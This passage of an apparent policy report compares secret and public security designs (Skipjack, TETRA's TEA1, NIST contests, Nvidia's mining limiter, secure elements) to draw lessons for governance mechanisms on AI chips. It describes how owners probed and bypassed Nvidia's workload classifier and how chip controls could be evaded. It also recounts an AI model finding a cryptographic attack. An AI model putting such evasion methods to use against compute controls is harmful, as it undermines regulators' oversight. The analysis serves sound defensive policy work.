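On 23 June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced the release of Skipjack. The stated reason was to let companies make software and smartcards that worked with the department's secure messaging system. But according to Schneier (1998), a cryptographer, that system accepted no other cipher and the NSA could not install the tamper-resistant cards fast enough, so it had to put Skipjack into software, where it would not stay secret for long.

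Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) report in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that they had their first results on 25 June, a day after the cipher appeared on NIST's website. Their strongest attack used an "impossible differential", meaning that a particular difference between two messages could never turn into a certain other difference 24 rounds later. Any key that implied it had done so must be wrong, so an attacker with enough pairs of messages could eliminate most of the keys.

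*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key. It also needs at least 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and 2⁶⁴ bits of memory, or about 2.3 million terabytes. It does not work on the full cipher, because eliminating keys would take longer than trying them all.

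The reviewers of 1993 had therefore been right about Skipjack, and the NSA had designed a sound cipher in secret. But its security margin was thin. Skipjack combines data with 320 simple operations called XORs, and Biham and colleagues found that removing just three of them produced a cipher that a personal computer could break in seconds. Schneier called the design sound but "very fragile". The NSA may have known exactly how much strength it needed, but with so thin a margin, a less experienced designer could easily produce an insecure cipher, and few outsiders would know unless the design was published.

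### Why Clipper failed, and what carries over

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. The government tried several new forms of escrow, then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed its export rules for encryption. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened this outcome, but that escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. Secrecy, the short checksum and opposition to government access each hurt the program somewhat, and they are relevant to AI chips to different degrees.

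Keeping Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, secret meant building it into hardware, which raised the price, and buyers had to trust a review panel that the government had chosen. The cost matters less for AI chips, since a mechanism built into the chip needs hardware anyway. The trust problem could be worse, because an export-control mechanism would have to satisfy foreign buyers in particular. Skipjack's classification barred foreigners from seeing it, and a confidential review that excluded foreign buyers would probably not reassure them.

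The government kept Skipjack secret mainly because anyone who learned it could write a strong cipher without the access function. That reason is much weaker for AI chips, because someone who reads a chip's governance logic still can't manufacture an equally powerful chip without that logic. Publishing the logic might still help an owner attack a chip.

Clipper's technical flaw, a 16-bit checksum, is easy to avoid today. Modern digital signatures are hundreds of bits long, and a chip that only checks them, as in Petrie's design, needs no shared secret. However, AI chip designers could repeat the reasoning that led to the flaw. They too will be under pressure to keep the mechanism small and fast, and they may reuse it for a purpose with different needs. For example, a 42-minute delay would deter someone making a phone call but not someone starting a training run that lasts for weeks.

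Clipper's wiretapper also only listened to calls, so it could not reject a false LEAF. A regulator checking a chip's location has an advantage because it can send fresh challenges and notice failures. It would have less of this advantage if it relied on an offline licence.

Many of Clipper's opponents did not want the government to hold their keys, however good the mechanism was, so publishing Skipjack would not have changed their minds. Froomkin points out that the escrow agencies did not have to check whether a request was justified, and that the president could lawfully have ordered secret changes to the rules for releasing keys.

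This objection partly applies to AI chips. A location check need not expose a customer's data or model, so it is less intrusive than a wiretap. But an operating licence lets someone other than the customer stop the chip, and Nvidia cited Clipper in 2025 as a warning against building such controls. Clipper's users could also buy something else. A legal requirement on the most advanced AI chips would leave buyers with fewer alternatives, which might make the mechanism harder to avoid but no more acceptable.

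Publishing a chip's rules would let buyers see what they were agreeing to, but Froomkin's complaint would still apply if one government could rewrite the rules in an update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the power to set and update the rules could be held by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. A quorum that included the buyer's own government would address the complaint more directly than publication could, though the United States might not want to share control over its export rules.

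## Secret radio ciphers and open cipher competitions

European engineers also designed secret ciphers in the 1990s, and theirs stayed secret for more than two decades. The ciphers protect radio traffic on Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA), a standard used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 120 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry body, published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to approved firms that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Meanwhile, NIST began choosing ciphers by open competition, in which anyone may try to break the entries.

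### How TETRA's ciphers came out

TETRA originally had four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, each with an 80-bit key. European emergency services use TEA2, and those elsewhere use TEA3. TEA1 is for general use and easy export, so it protects pipelines, railways, electricity grids and some police forces outside Europe. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*, the Dutch firm Philips Crypto developed it in 1996 and 1997 for ETSI's expert group, whose other members then evaluated it. ETSI also required radio makers to protect the ciphers against reverse engineering.

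Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, got past that protection. They explain in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) that they began with firmware from amateur radio forums. Some of it contained an encrypted block, which suggested that the ciphers were in software. Radios without such a block probably had the ciphers in a chip's circuitry, and the team avoided them because reverse-engineering hardware takes far more time and money.

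The team chose a common Motorola radio. Its processor decrypted the cipher code only inside a protected area that the radio's other software couldn't read. The team exploited a programming mistake to run its own code on the radio, and reached a second processor core because nobody had configured the memory protection between the two cores. It then used a side channel, tiny differences in how long decryption took, to work out the key to the encrypted cipher code.

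TEA1 turned out to compress its 80-bit key into 32 bits before encrypting. An eavesdropper therefore has to try only about 4.3 billion keys, which took the researchers 52 seconds on a graphics card from 2016. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. The eavesdropper doesn't have to transmit anything, so the victim can't notice, and the attack works on old recordings.

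### Who knew about the short key

The reduction was deliberate. One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum that it was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the code. Responding to the findings in July, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. Those rules explain why the key was short but not why ETSI hid its length, since a cipher with an openly 32-bit key would presumably have met them too.

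Customers seem to have been the last to know about the weakness. Radio makers had the specification. American officials apparently knew by 2006, since a leaked diplomatic cable about Italian TETRA radios for Iran described the encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023). Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Midnight Blue judged in its conference slides, *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), that the most capable adversaries probably had the specifications too, through theft or manufacturers in their own countries.

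Meijer and colleagues found four other vulnerabilities. The most serious lets an attacker with a false base station reset a radio's clock, so that the radio reuses old encryption and reveals the contents of earlier messages. It affects all of the ciphers. Anyone could have worked it out from the published part of the standard, but apparently nobody reported it in over 20 years. The researchers suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA at all, and without the ciphers an outsider would have struggled to test the attack. Publishing part of a design may therefore attract few more reviewers than publishing none of it.

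The secret committee produced at least one apparently sound cipher, TEA2, in which the researchers found no serious weakness. The NSA's closed process did the same with Skipjack. TEA3 contains an odd lookup table in which two inputs give the same output, possibly because of a single wrong bit. A Bochum cryptographer who examined the table couldn't see a way to exploit this.

### ETSI defends secrecy, then gives it up

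In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, defended the policy to the journalist Zetter (2023). He said that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security" and that governments had strongly recommended secrecy. He also said that he knew of no attacks on TETRA and that users with sensitive traffic should add a second layer of encryption. He pointed out that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the flaws were in the protocol rather than the secret ciphers.

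Some of this reasoning is weak. Murgatroyd agreed with Zetter that an intelligence agency reading TETRA traffic would not announce it. He also assumed that a 32-bit key had been long enough 25 years earlier, because computing power had doubled every 18 months since then. By that rule, the 1998 equivalent of the researchers' graphics card would have needed about two and a half days to break the key, and a government could have bought many of them.

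Murgatroyd was more open to a compromise that Zetter suggested, in which outside researchers would examine a secret cipher confidentially and publish their findings once ETSI had fixed the problems. This would have been much better than silence. But TEA1's customers most needed to know the length of its key, which ETSI had treated as part of the secret.

ETSI had by then introduced three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and meant to keep them secret as well. In October 2023 its committee agreed to publish all seven. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". The decision came about 25 years too late for TEA1, which no one can strengthen without making it incompatible with existing radios. A network that changes to another cipher has to update or replace every radio.

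As an interim measure, ETSI advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, the second layer that Murgatroyd had recommended. Meijer and colleagues had warned that they couldn't vouch for it, because the products were proprietary and hard to obtain. They later extracted one from a Sepura radio. Their talk at a Dutch hacker camp, WHY2025 (2025), described a variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and flaws that let an attacker insert false speech or replay old text messages.

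According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, export control was apparently again the reason for the reduction, which the makers had not made clear to customers. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) quotes reporting that it was unclear who used the weakened version or whether they knew it was weakened. If each guess took as long as with TEA1, one 2016 graphics card would need about 28 years to try every 56-bit key, but 1,000 cards would need about ten days.

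### Competitions to break each other's ciphers

NIST did the opposite when it replaced DES. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher, as long as the design was public. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. Two Belgian cryptographers designed the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST later ran a similar contest for post-quantum algorithms, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, and then asked for additional signature schemes.

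| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography | Additional post-quantum signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's call | 1997 | 2016 | 2022 |
| First round | 15 designs (1998) | 69 designs (2017) | 40 designs (2023) |
| Second round | 5 designs (1999) | 26 designs (2019) | 14 designs (2024) |
| Third round | None | 15 designs (2020) | Under way in 2026 |
| Result | One chosen in 2000, standard in 2001 | Four chosen in 2022, first three standards in 2024 | None yet |
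| Examples of entries broken or weakened in public | Magenta (1998) | Rainbow and SIKE (2022) | HAWK (2026) |

A competition also reduces the risk that nobody will study a published design. Entrants have a reason to attack their rivals' designs, and academics can build a career on breaking a well-known candidate, but neither incentive existed for TETRA.

Open review can still be slow to find flaws. SIKE had been public for more than four years when two researchers broke it with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. A year earlier, someone judging by the absence of attacks would have thought SIKE fairly safe. But NIST had not made it a standard and still had other candidates.

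### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a kind of algorithm a chip could use to sign a location report or check a licence. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review and was in the third round when an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack.

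HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of working out how a disguised lattice matches a known one. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make the problem easier if an attacker could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude read the literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

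The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack, with code that demonstrates it, on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

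HAWK and TEA1 both turned out weaker than their key sizes suggested, but nobody had to replace any equipment because of HAWK. Its designers and reviewers only wasted some work. Two years of human review had missed something that a model found in 60 hours, which is less reassuring. Attackers can use such models too, and a public design gives them everything they need to start. However, publishing the design also lets anyone with $100,000 check a cipher before people depend on it, while only insiders and people who steal the design can check a secret one.

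Checking the results may become harder than finding them. In the same project, the model made an attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The model found this improvement in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They couldn't run the attack to test it because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it can be run from start to finish.

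### Publishing a design without publishing the attack

A designer can publish a cipher and still want people who break it to keep quiet for a while. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

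The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The affected algorithms are presumably public, as internet standards generally are, so this is a case of a secret attack on an open design.

Withholding the attack makes sense here because defenders only need to know that they should switch and what to switch to, and the companies told them both. But outsiders can't judge how urgent the problem is or which systems to change first. They do have some confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which said the discovery was new and valid after the United States briefed it (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). This resembles the confidential review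 of Skipjack, except that here the insiders were warning of a danger, not vouching for a product their government wanted people to buy.

A flaw may not stay secret for long. In Rescorla's terms, whether it does depends on the chance that somebody else finds it too. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, that chance is high.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had made a related point the day before the announcement, after US agencies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess and repair them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.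 She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. It is close to Shannon's assumption that the enemy will eventually learn the system, so keeping an attack secret helps only if defenders use the time to replace what is broken.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled another discovery differently. On 30 November it published a quantum attack on some problems related to NIST's new lattice standards, two weeks after showing it to outside cryptographers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers explained that, against the current standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and building systems so that users can replace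 any one algorithm quickly.

| Flaw | Was the design public? | First to be told | Delay before publication | Could attackers use it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1's short key | No | Dutch cybersecurity agency, December 2021 | About 19 months | Yes, on radios in use |
| HAWK's symmetry | Yes | HAWK's designers, June 2026 | One to two months | No, nobody had deployed HAWK |
| Quantum attack on lattices | Yes | Outside cryptographers, November 2026 | Two weeks | No, the computation is far too large |
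| December 2026 findings | Presumably | US government | Methods still withheld | Not immediately, according to the companies |

The delay depended mostly on who was using the system and whether they could repair it. A chip maker could follow the same practice by publishing its design early and agreeing in advance how long people who find an attack should keep it private. If the flaw is in the hardware of chips already in use, the maker could use that time only to revoke keys or change the next generation of chips.

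### How far a cipher resembles a chip

Reviewers can judge a cipher more fully from its published specification than they can judge a chip from its published design. TEA1's key reduction takes a few lines of code, and anyone who reads them can see that the key loses 48 bits. Someone reading a chip's RTL might find an equivalent weakness in the governance logic, but would not learn how well the finished chip resists fault injection. An open competition therefore seems feasible for the governance logic and its protocols, at least if they are small, but reviewers would be largely unable to judge the physical protection.

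The TETRA case partly supports secrecy. The Midnight Blue team avoided radios that seemed to have their ciphers in hardware, so a closed circuit did deter three capable researchers. It might not deter a state, and the researchers could choose an easier radio that contained the same cipher. AI chips could have the same weakness if their maker puts one secret mechanism into several products, because an attacker will start with the least protected one. Once the secret was out, reading each further TEA1 channel took about a minute of computing.

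Replacement is harder for chips too. NIST could lose HAWK and go on with other candidates, and websites can change their encryption through software updates. A regulator that relies on one mechanism built into a million chips has no ready replacement. With Petrie's operating licences, for example, the regulator couldn't replace a signature check fixed in silicon if the mathematics behind it failed. A designer could include two signature schemes based on different mathematics and require a licence to pass both, so that an attacker would have to break both, but this would require a larger circuit.

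TEA1's export history is probably what foreign buyers of AI chips would remember. Sellers gave TEA1's buyers a product that was weaker than advertised, to satisfy a rule that many of them didn't know about, and the people who could have told them were bound to secrecy. A location check doesn't need such concealment, since it can work even when the buyer knows exactly what it reports. But a buyer who can't examine the chip can't tell whether the mechanism only checks location or also weakens the chip's encryption.

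## Nvidia's mining limiter: a closed restriction on graphics cards

In 2021, for commercial reasons, Nvidia began selling graphics cards with an unpublished mechanism that restricted what their owners could compute. Owners could earn money by mining Ether, the Ethereum network's currency, which meant running a fixed calculation, called a hash, as many times a second as possible. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a top card earned about $15 a day early that year, and that miners bought cards by the pallet while gamers found them sold out. Nvidia decided to halve the mining speed of some consumer cards and leave games at full speed.

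The first card with the limiter was the RTX 3060, which went on sale for $329 on 25 February 2021. A week earlier, Wuebbling (2021) announced for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's drivers, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining, but he didn't say which ones. A spokesman added that "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware) prevented people from removing the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

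Smith and Cutress thought the limit might work, but saw a real chance that it would not last. They compared it to digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films and games they have bought, and pointed out that miners had to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Rohlf later compared governance mechanisms for AI chips to digital rights management too. The limit worked at first. In *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*, Sandhu (2021) measured the RTX 3060 at 22 million hashes a second (MH/s) on launch day, compared with 51 for the unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti.

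### A mistake by Nvidia

The limit lasted less than three weeks. In March Nvidia released a new driver, version 470.05, to software developers and members of a Windows testing programme. On 15 March a hardware journalist found that installing it raised his card's speed from 21.7 to 41 MH/s, according to *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021). Some earlier reports of a hack were wrong because the miners involved were producing a different currency.

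Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already uploaded copies elsewhere. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021) noted in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely.

The driver let owners bypass the limit without revealing how the detection worked, though it did reveal some of Nvidia's other checks. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* explains that the limit returned after a few minutes if the card had no display attached or was not the computer's main card. Smith mentions another check, on the width of the card's data connection, which is often narrow in machines built for mining. These checks, and the lack of a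 Linux version, made the driver less useful to large mining operations than to someone with one card at home.

Nvidia repaired the limiter with a revised chip that had a new hardware identifier, according to igor'sLAB's *Is the Empire striking back?*, and with firmware that blocked drivers below a minimum version. For the cards that Nvidia restricted next, the minimum was 466.71. The faulty driver has a higher version number, so presumably the new identifier blocked it instead. Nvidia could do nothing about the cards it had already sold.

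Publishing the design would not have stopped an employee from releasing the wrong code. It might have reduced the damage, because a reviewer who saw that the card accepted any signed driver could have asked what would happen if Nvidia signed a bad one. But Nvidia's own engineers could have asked this fairly standard question without publishing anything. The maker of a governance mechanism will probably need development firmware with the mechanism turned off. It should sign that firmware with a key that chips on sale reject, since otherwise one leaked copy could unlock every chip.

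### Finding the limit by trial

On 18 May 2021 Nvidia extended the restriction to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that their boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Buyers therefore knew that a restriction existed and roughly what it did, but Nvidia still gave few technical details.

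Cards already sold stayed unrestricted because their owners could keep the old drivers. Nvidia also exempted its top model, the RTX 3090. Rohlf warns of the same gap in AI chip governance. If some equally capable chips lack a governance mechanism, anyone who wants to avoid it will buy those.

On 15 August a new version of the mining program NBMiner let LHR cards mine at 68% to 70% of full speed, up from 50%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). It left the limiter in place and apparently kept the card's activity just below the level that triggered it. Users could adjust the setting, and one reported in a forum discussion, *NBMiner update unlocks up to 70% of NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR series*, that a setting of 70 brought the limit back and 69 did not.

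Another program, T-Rex, automated the search. The release notes for *T-Rex 0.25.15* describe a mode that could raise the speed every five minutes and lower it if the limiter triggered more than once in two hours. An earlier version, *T-Rex 0.24.0*, mined Ether at about 30% of full speed and used the capacity the limiter left idle to mine a second currency at about 70%.

According to the release notes, T-Rex also offered its unlocking feature for a currency called Ergo. This suggests that the limiter slowed Ergo mining too, although Nvidia's two announcements mention only Ethereum. Buyers had no way to check what else the limiter covered.

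### A classifier that its target can query

The limiter was a workload classifier, a rule that measures what a chip is doing and determines whether that activity is restricted. Anyone who has the chip can test such a rule as often as they like by running different workloads and seeing whether the chip slows down. On LHR cards, each wrong guess lost the owner about 20 seconds of mining, and Nvidia did not learn of it.

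Keeping a limiter's thresholds secret gains very little time. Suppose the rule is a single threshold between 50% and 100% of full speed. An owner can find it to within one percentage point in six trials by testing the midpoint and halving the remaining range each time. At two hours per trial, this takes 12 hours. If the rule has 20 thresholds that the owner can test separately, the search needs 120 trials, which would take ten days on one card or 12 hours on 20 cards.

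Keeping secret which measurements the rule uses helps more, because the owner first has to guess what to vary. That may be why the miners stalled at around 70% for several months, but their task was also unusually hard. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random reads from memory, which makes it easy to tell apart from games and most other computing. Miners couldn't change this, since the network accepts only the results of one algorithm. AI developers would have much more freedom to evade a classifier for AI training, because they can rearrange a training run in many ways and still get a useful model.

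A designer could make it harder for the owner to learn the rule by testing the chip. The chip might lock after a few suspicious runs until the regulator unlocks it, but this would also lock the chips of customers whose legitimate work looked like training. Or the chip could send signed measurements to the regulator and leave the decision to a server, so that the owner never sees whether a particular run was flagged. This is the hidden camera in Swire's model. It works only while the chip is connected. The regulator also has to delay its response, or the owner will learn the rule from the response, and a training run might be over before the regulator acts.

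The other option is to avoid classification. Petrie's operating licence, for example, counts operations whatever they are for, so an owner who knows how the counter works has no hidden boundary to look for. However, the regulator then has to license harmless work too.

### The Lapsus$ theft

Nvidia suffered a cyberattack on 23 February 2022. It confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data, including "schematics, driver, firmware", according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. The group also offered to sell a way around the LHR limit for $1 million, according to TechRadar's *Hackers demanding million-dollar prize for leaked Nvidia GPU mining bypass*.

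Lapsus$ first demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. It then demanded that Nvidia publish its drivers as open-source software "from now on and forever", the news site Forkast reported. Nvidia refused to remove the limiter. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees. It also leaked source code for DLSS, which sharpens images in games.

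It is less clear whether the thieves had the limiter's rules. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* said they might be bluffing, and a supposed unlocking program released a week earlier had turned out to be malware. There seems to be no public evidence that Lapsus$ released the rules or sold a working bypass.

The clearest harm came from stolen signing keys. The leak included two certificates for signing Nvidia software. Both had expired, the later one in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, and criminals used them to pass off malware as Nvidia's, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. If Nvidia had published the limiter's design, Lapsus$ could not have threatened to reveal it or asked $1 million for what it had learned from it, but the passwords and signing keys would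 have been just as exposed. For an AI chip, the signing keys matter most, because whoever holds a current one may be able to sign firmware that does not enforce the rules.

Lapsus$ also announced its theft, because it wanted something from Nvidia. A government that stole the source code of a governance mechanism would keep quiet, and the regulator might go on assuming the design was secret.

### The full unlock

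On 7 May 2022, the Slovenian company NiceHash released mining software that removed the limit from most LHR cards (絵踏, 2022). Tom's Hardware tested the software and confirmed that it worked (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Twelve days later, NiceHash recovered 90% of the mining speed on the two models with a newer version of the limiter, LHRv3, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

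| Date | What changed | Card | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's faulty driver | RTX 3060 | 21.7 MH/s | 41 MH/s |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's tuning | LHR cards | 50% of full speed | 68–70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 MH/s | 108–110 MH/s |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash's partial unlock of LHRv3 | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB | About 50% of full speed | 90% |
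| October 2022 | Nvidia's own removal of the limit | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 MH/s | Over 103 MH/s |

Tom's Hardware gives the limited speed as 77 MH/s, which is about 70% of the unlocked speed, so this figure probably already included the gains from 2021.

NiceHash didn't explain its method. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests this was probably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. The NBMiner team also achieved a full unlock, and both programs were closed-source, according to Wilson's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Crypto Mining Unlocked In Linux*. The unlock came about ten weeks after the theft, so stolen code may have helped, but Tom's Hardware doesn't mention any connection, and the miners may have found the unlock through further experiment alone.

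Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. The next month, Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that PC Gamer confirmed the change by mining a similar currency, though mining it was no longer profitable.

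### What secrecy gained

The LHR limiter held cards to about 50% of their unrestricted mining speed for 11 weeks and about 70% for another 38. Over that period, a miner who always used the latest software lost roughly a third of the Ether that an unrestricted card would have produced. The limiter was a partial success, since it had to last only until Ethereum mining ended, and secrecy probably contributed to that success. If Nvidia had published the detection rule in May 2021, NBMiner's developers would not have needed until August to find a safe setting, and the full unlock might have come months earlier.

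Publication would have made up for that only if it had attracted useful reviewers, which seems unlikely. The people who knew most about mining on Nvidia's cards wanted the limit gone, and they could sell any flaw they found. This is close to the situation that Park and Park model, except that there were hardly any well-meaning bug hunters to attract. Outsiders might still have told Nvidia before launch that its rule was easy to probe, but it's not obvious that Nvidia could have written a much better one.

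### How far the comparison goes

Little money was at stake in breaking the limiter compared with a restriction on AI chips. An unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in mining profit, whereas 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each cost $300 million. The $1 million that Lapsus$ wanted for its bypass is a third of 1% of that. A smuggler or a government could put in far more effort than the mining companies did, including laboratory attacks, which nobody needed against the limiter.

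On the other hand, a huge number of graphics card owners wanted to defeat the limiter, and a few software teams could supply all of them with a workaround. AI chips have fewer and larger buyers. A company that found a way around the mechanism on its chips would have less reason to share it, but might have tens of thousands of chips to use it on.

The cards also had no secure enclosure. This probably made little difference, because the leaked driver and the mining programs worked without anyone opening a card. An enclosure around an AI chip also would not stop an owner from tuning a workload to stay below a threshold.

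Inspections and penalties might have mattered more. Nobody inspected miners' machines, and Nvidia announced no penalty for bypassing the limit, so NiceHash could advertise its unlock. A legal ban would at least have forced developers to distribute such software covertly. Inspectors could also look for forbidden firmware, and the attestation in Nvidia's current data-centre chips might let them do some of this remotely. However, attestation would not have detected NBMiner's tuning, because the approved firmware was running and the limiter was working as Nvidia had designed it.

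## Certified security chips whose designs are confidential

The makers of chips for bank cards, passports and payment terminals also keep their designs secret, but unlike Nvidia with its limiter, they pay licensed laboratories to examine and attack the chips before sale. These chips, often called secure elements, face much the same threat as a governance mechanism, because a thief or a dishonest owner can take one to a laboratory and attack it undisturbed. They have resisted attack far longer than the limiter did, so they are the best evidence for secrecy.

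The argument for secrecy here is that physical security favours the attacker. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call hardware security "more offense-dominant than cryptographic security" and think this is probably why its makers so often rely on obscurity. They don't explain the difference. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work with almost no extra effort from the designer, so a good cipher can be made so hard to break that keeping its design secret adds no noticeable protection. Chip designers have no comparably easy way to double the work of a physical attack. If a skilled team needs six months to break into a chip with the design in hand and twelve months without it, secrecy has doubled the protection.

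A regulator may also need only a delay. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation comes out. If new generations arrive every year or two, a defence that lasts about six years would cover most of the time a chip is useful for frontier development.

### How laboratories score an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, including chips. The manufacturer shows a licensed laboratory its design documents and source code, and the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. A certification body, such as Germany's cybersecurity agency, then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In Europe, the public can read a report on the evaluation and a description of the threats the chip is meant to resist, but not the design.

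*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scoring rules for such chips. Testing a new chip is expected to take a laboratory about three person-months. The laboratory then estimates how hard each attack it finds would be for an outsider. It gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of chips and equipment the attack requires, and sometimes for access to special samples with defences switched off.

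The laboratory scores the work in two phases. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another chip, with instructions from the first attacker. These correspond roughly to F and c in the cost formula F + cN. The laboratory adds the two scores, and the total determines the class of attacker that the chip can resist:

| Class of attacker resisted | Total score |
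|---|---|
| High | 31 or more |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| None | 15 or less |

The easiest attack matters most, since one practical attack that scores below 31 is enough to keep a chip out of the top class.

Public knowledge of the design scores nothing. In the identification phase, documents that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement score 2, documents that only particular teams can see score 4, and "critical" documents score 6. The manufacturer must keep critical documents in a physically protected place and show them only to people who need them, and auditors visit its sites to check. Showing them to the laboratory doesn't lower the score. Six points is more than the 5 that an attack gains by taking over a month to develop instead of under an hour, or by needing a tool that costs over €200,000.

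### One attack, rated with and without the design

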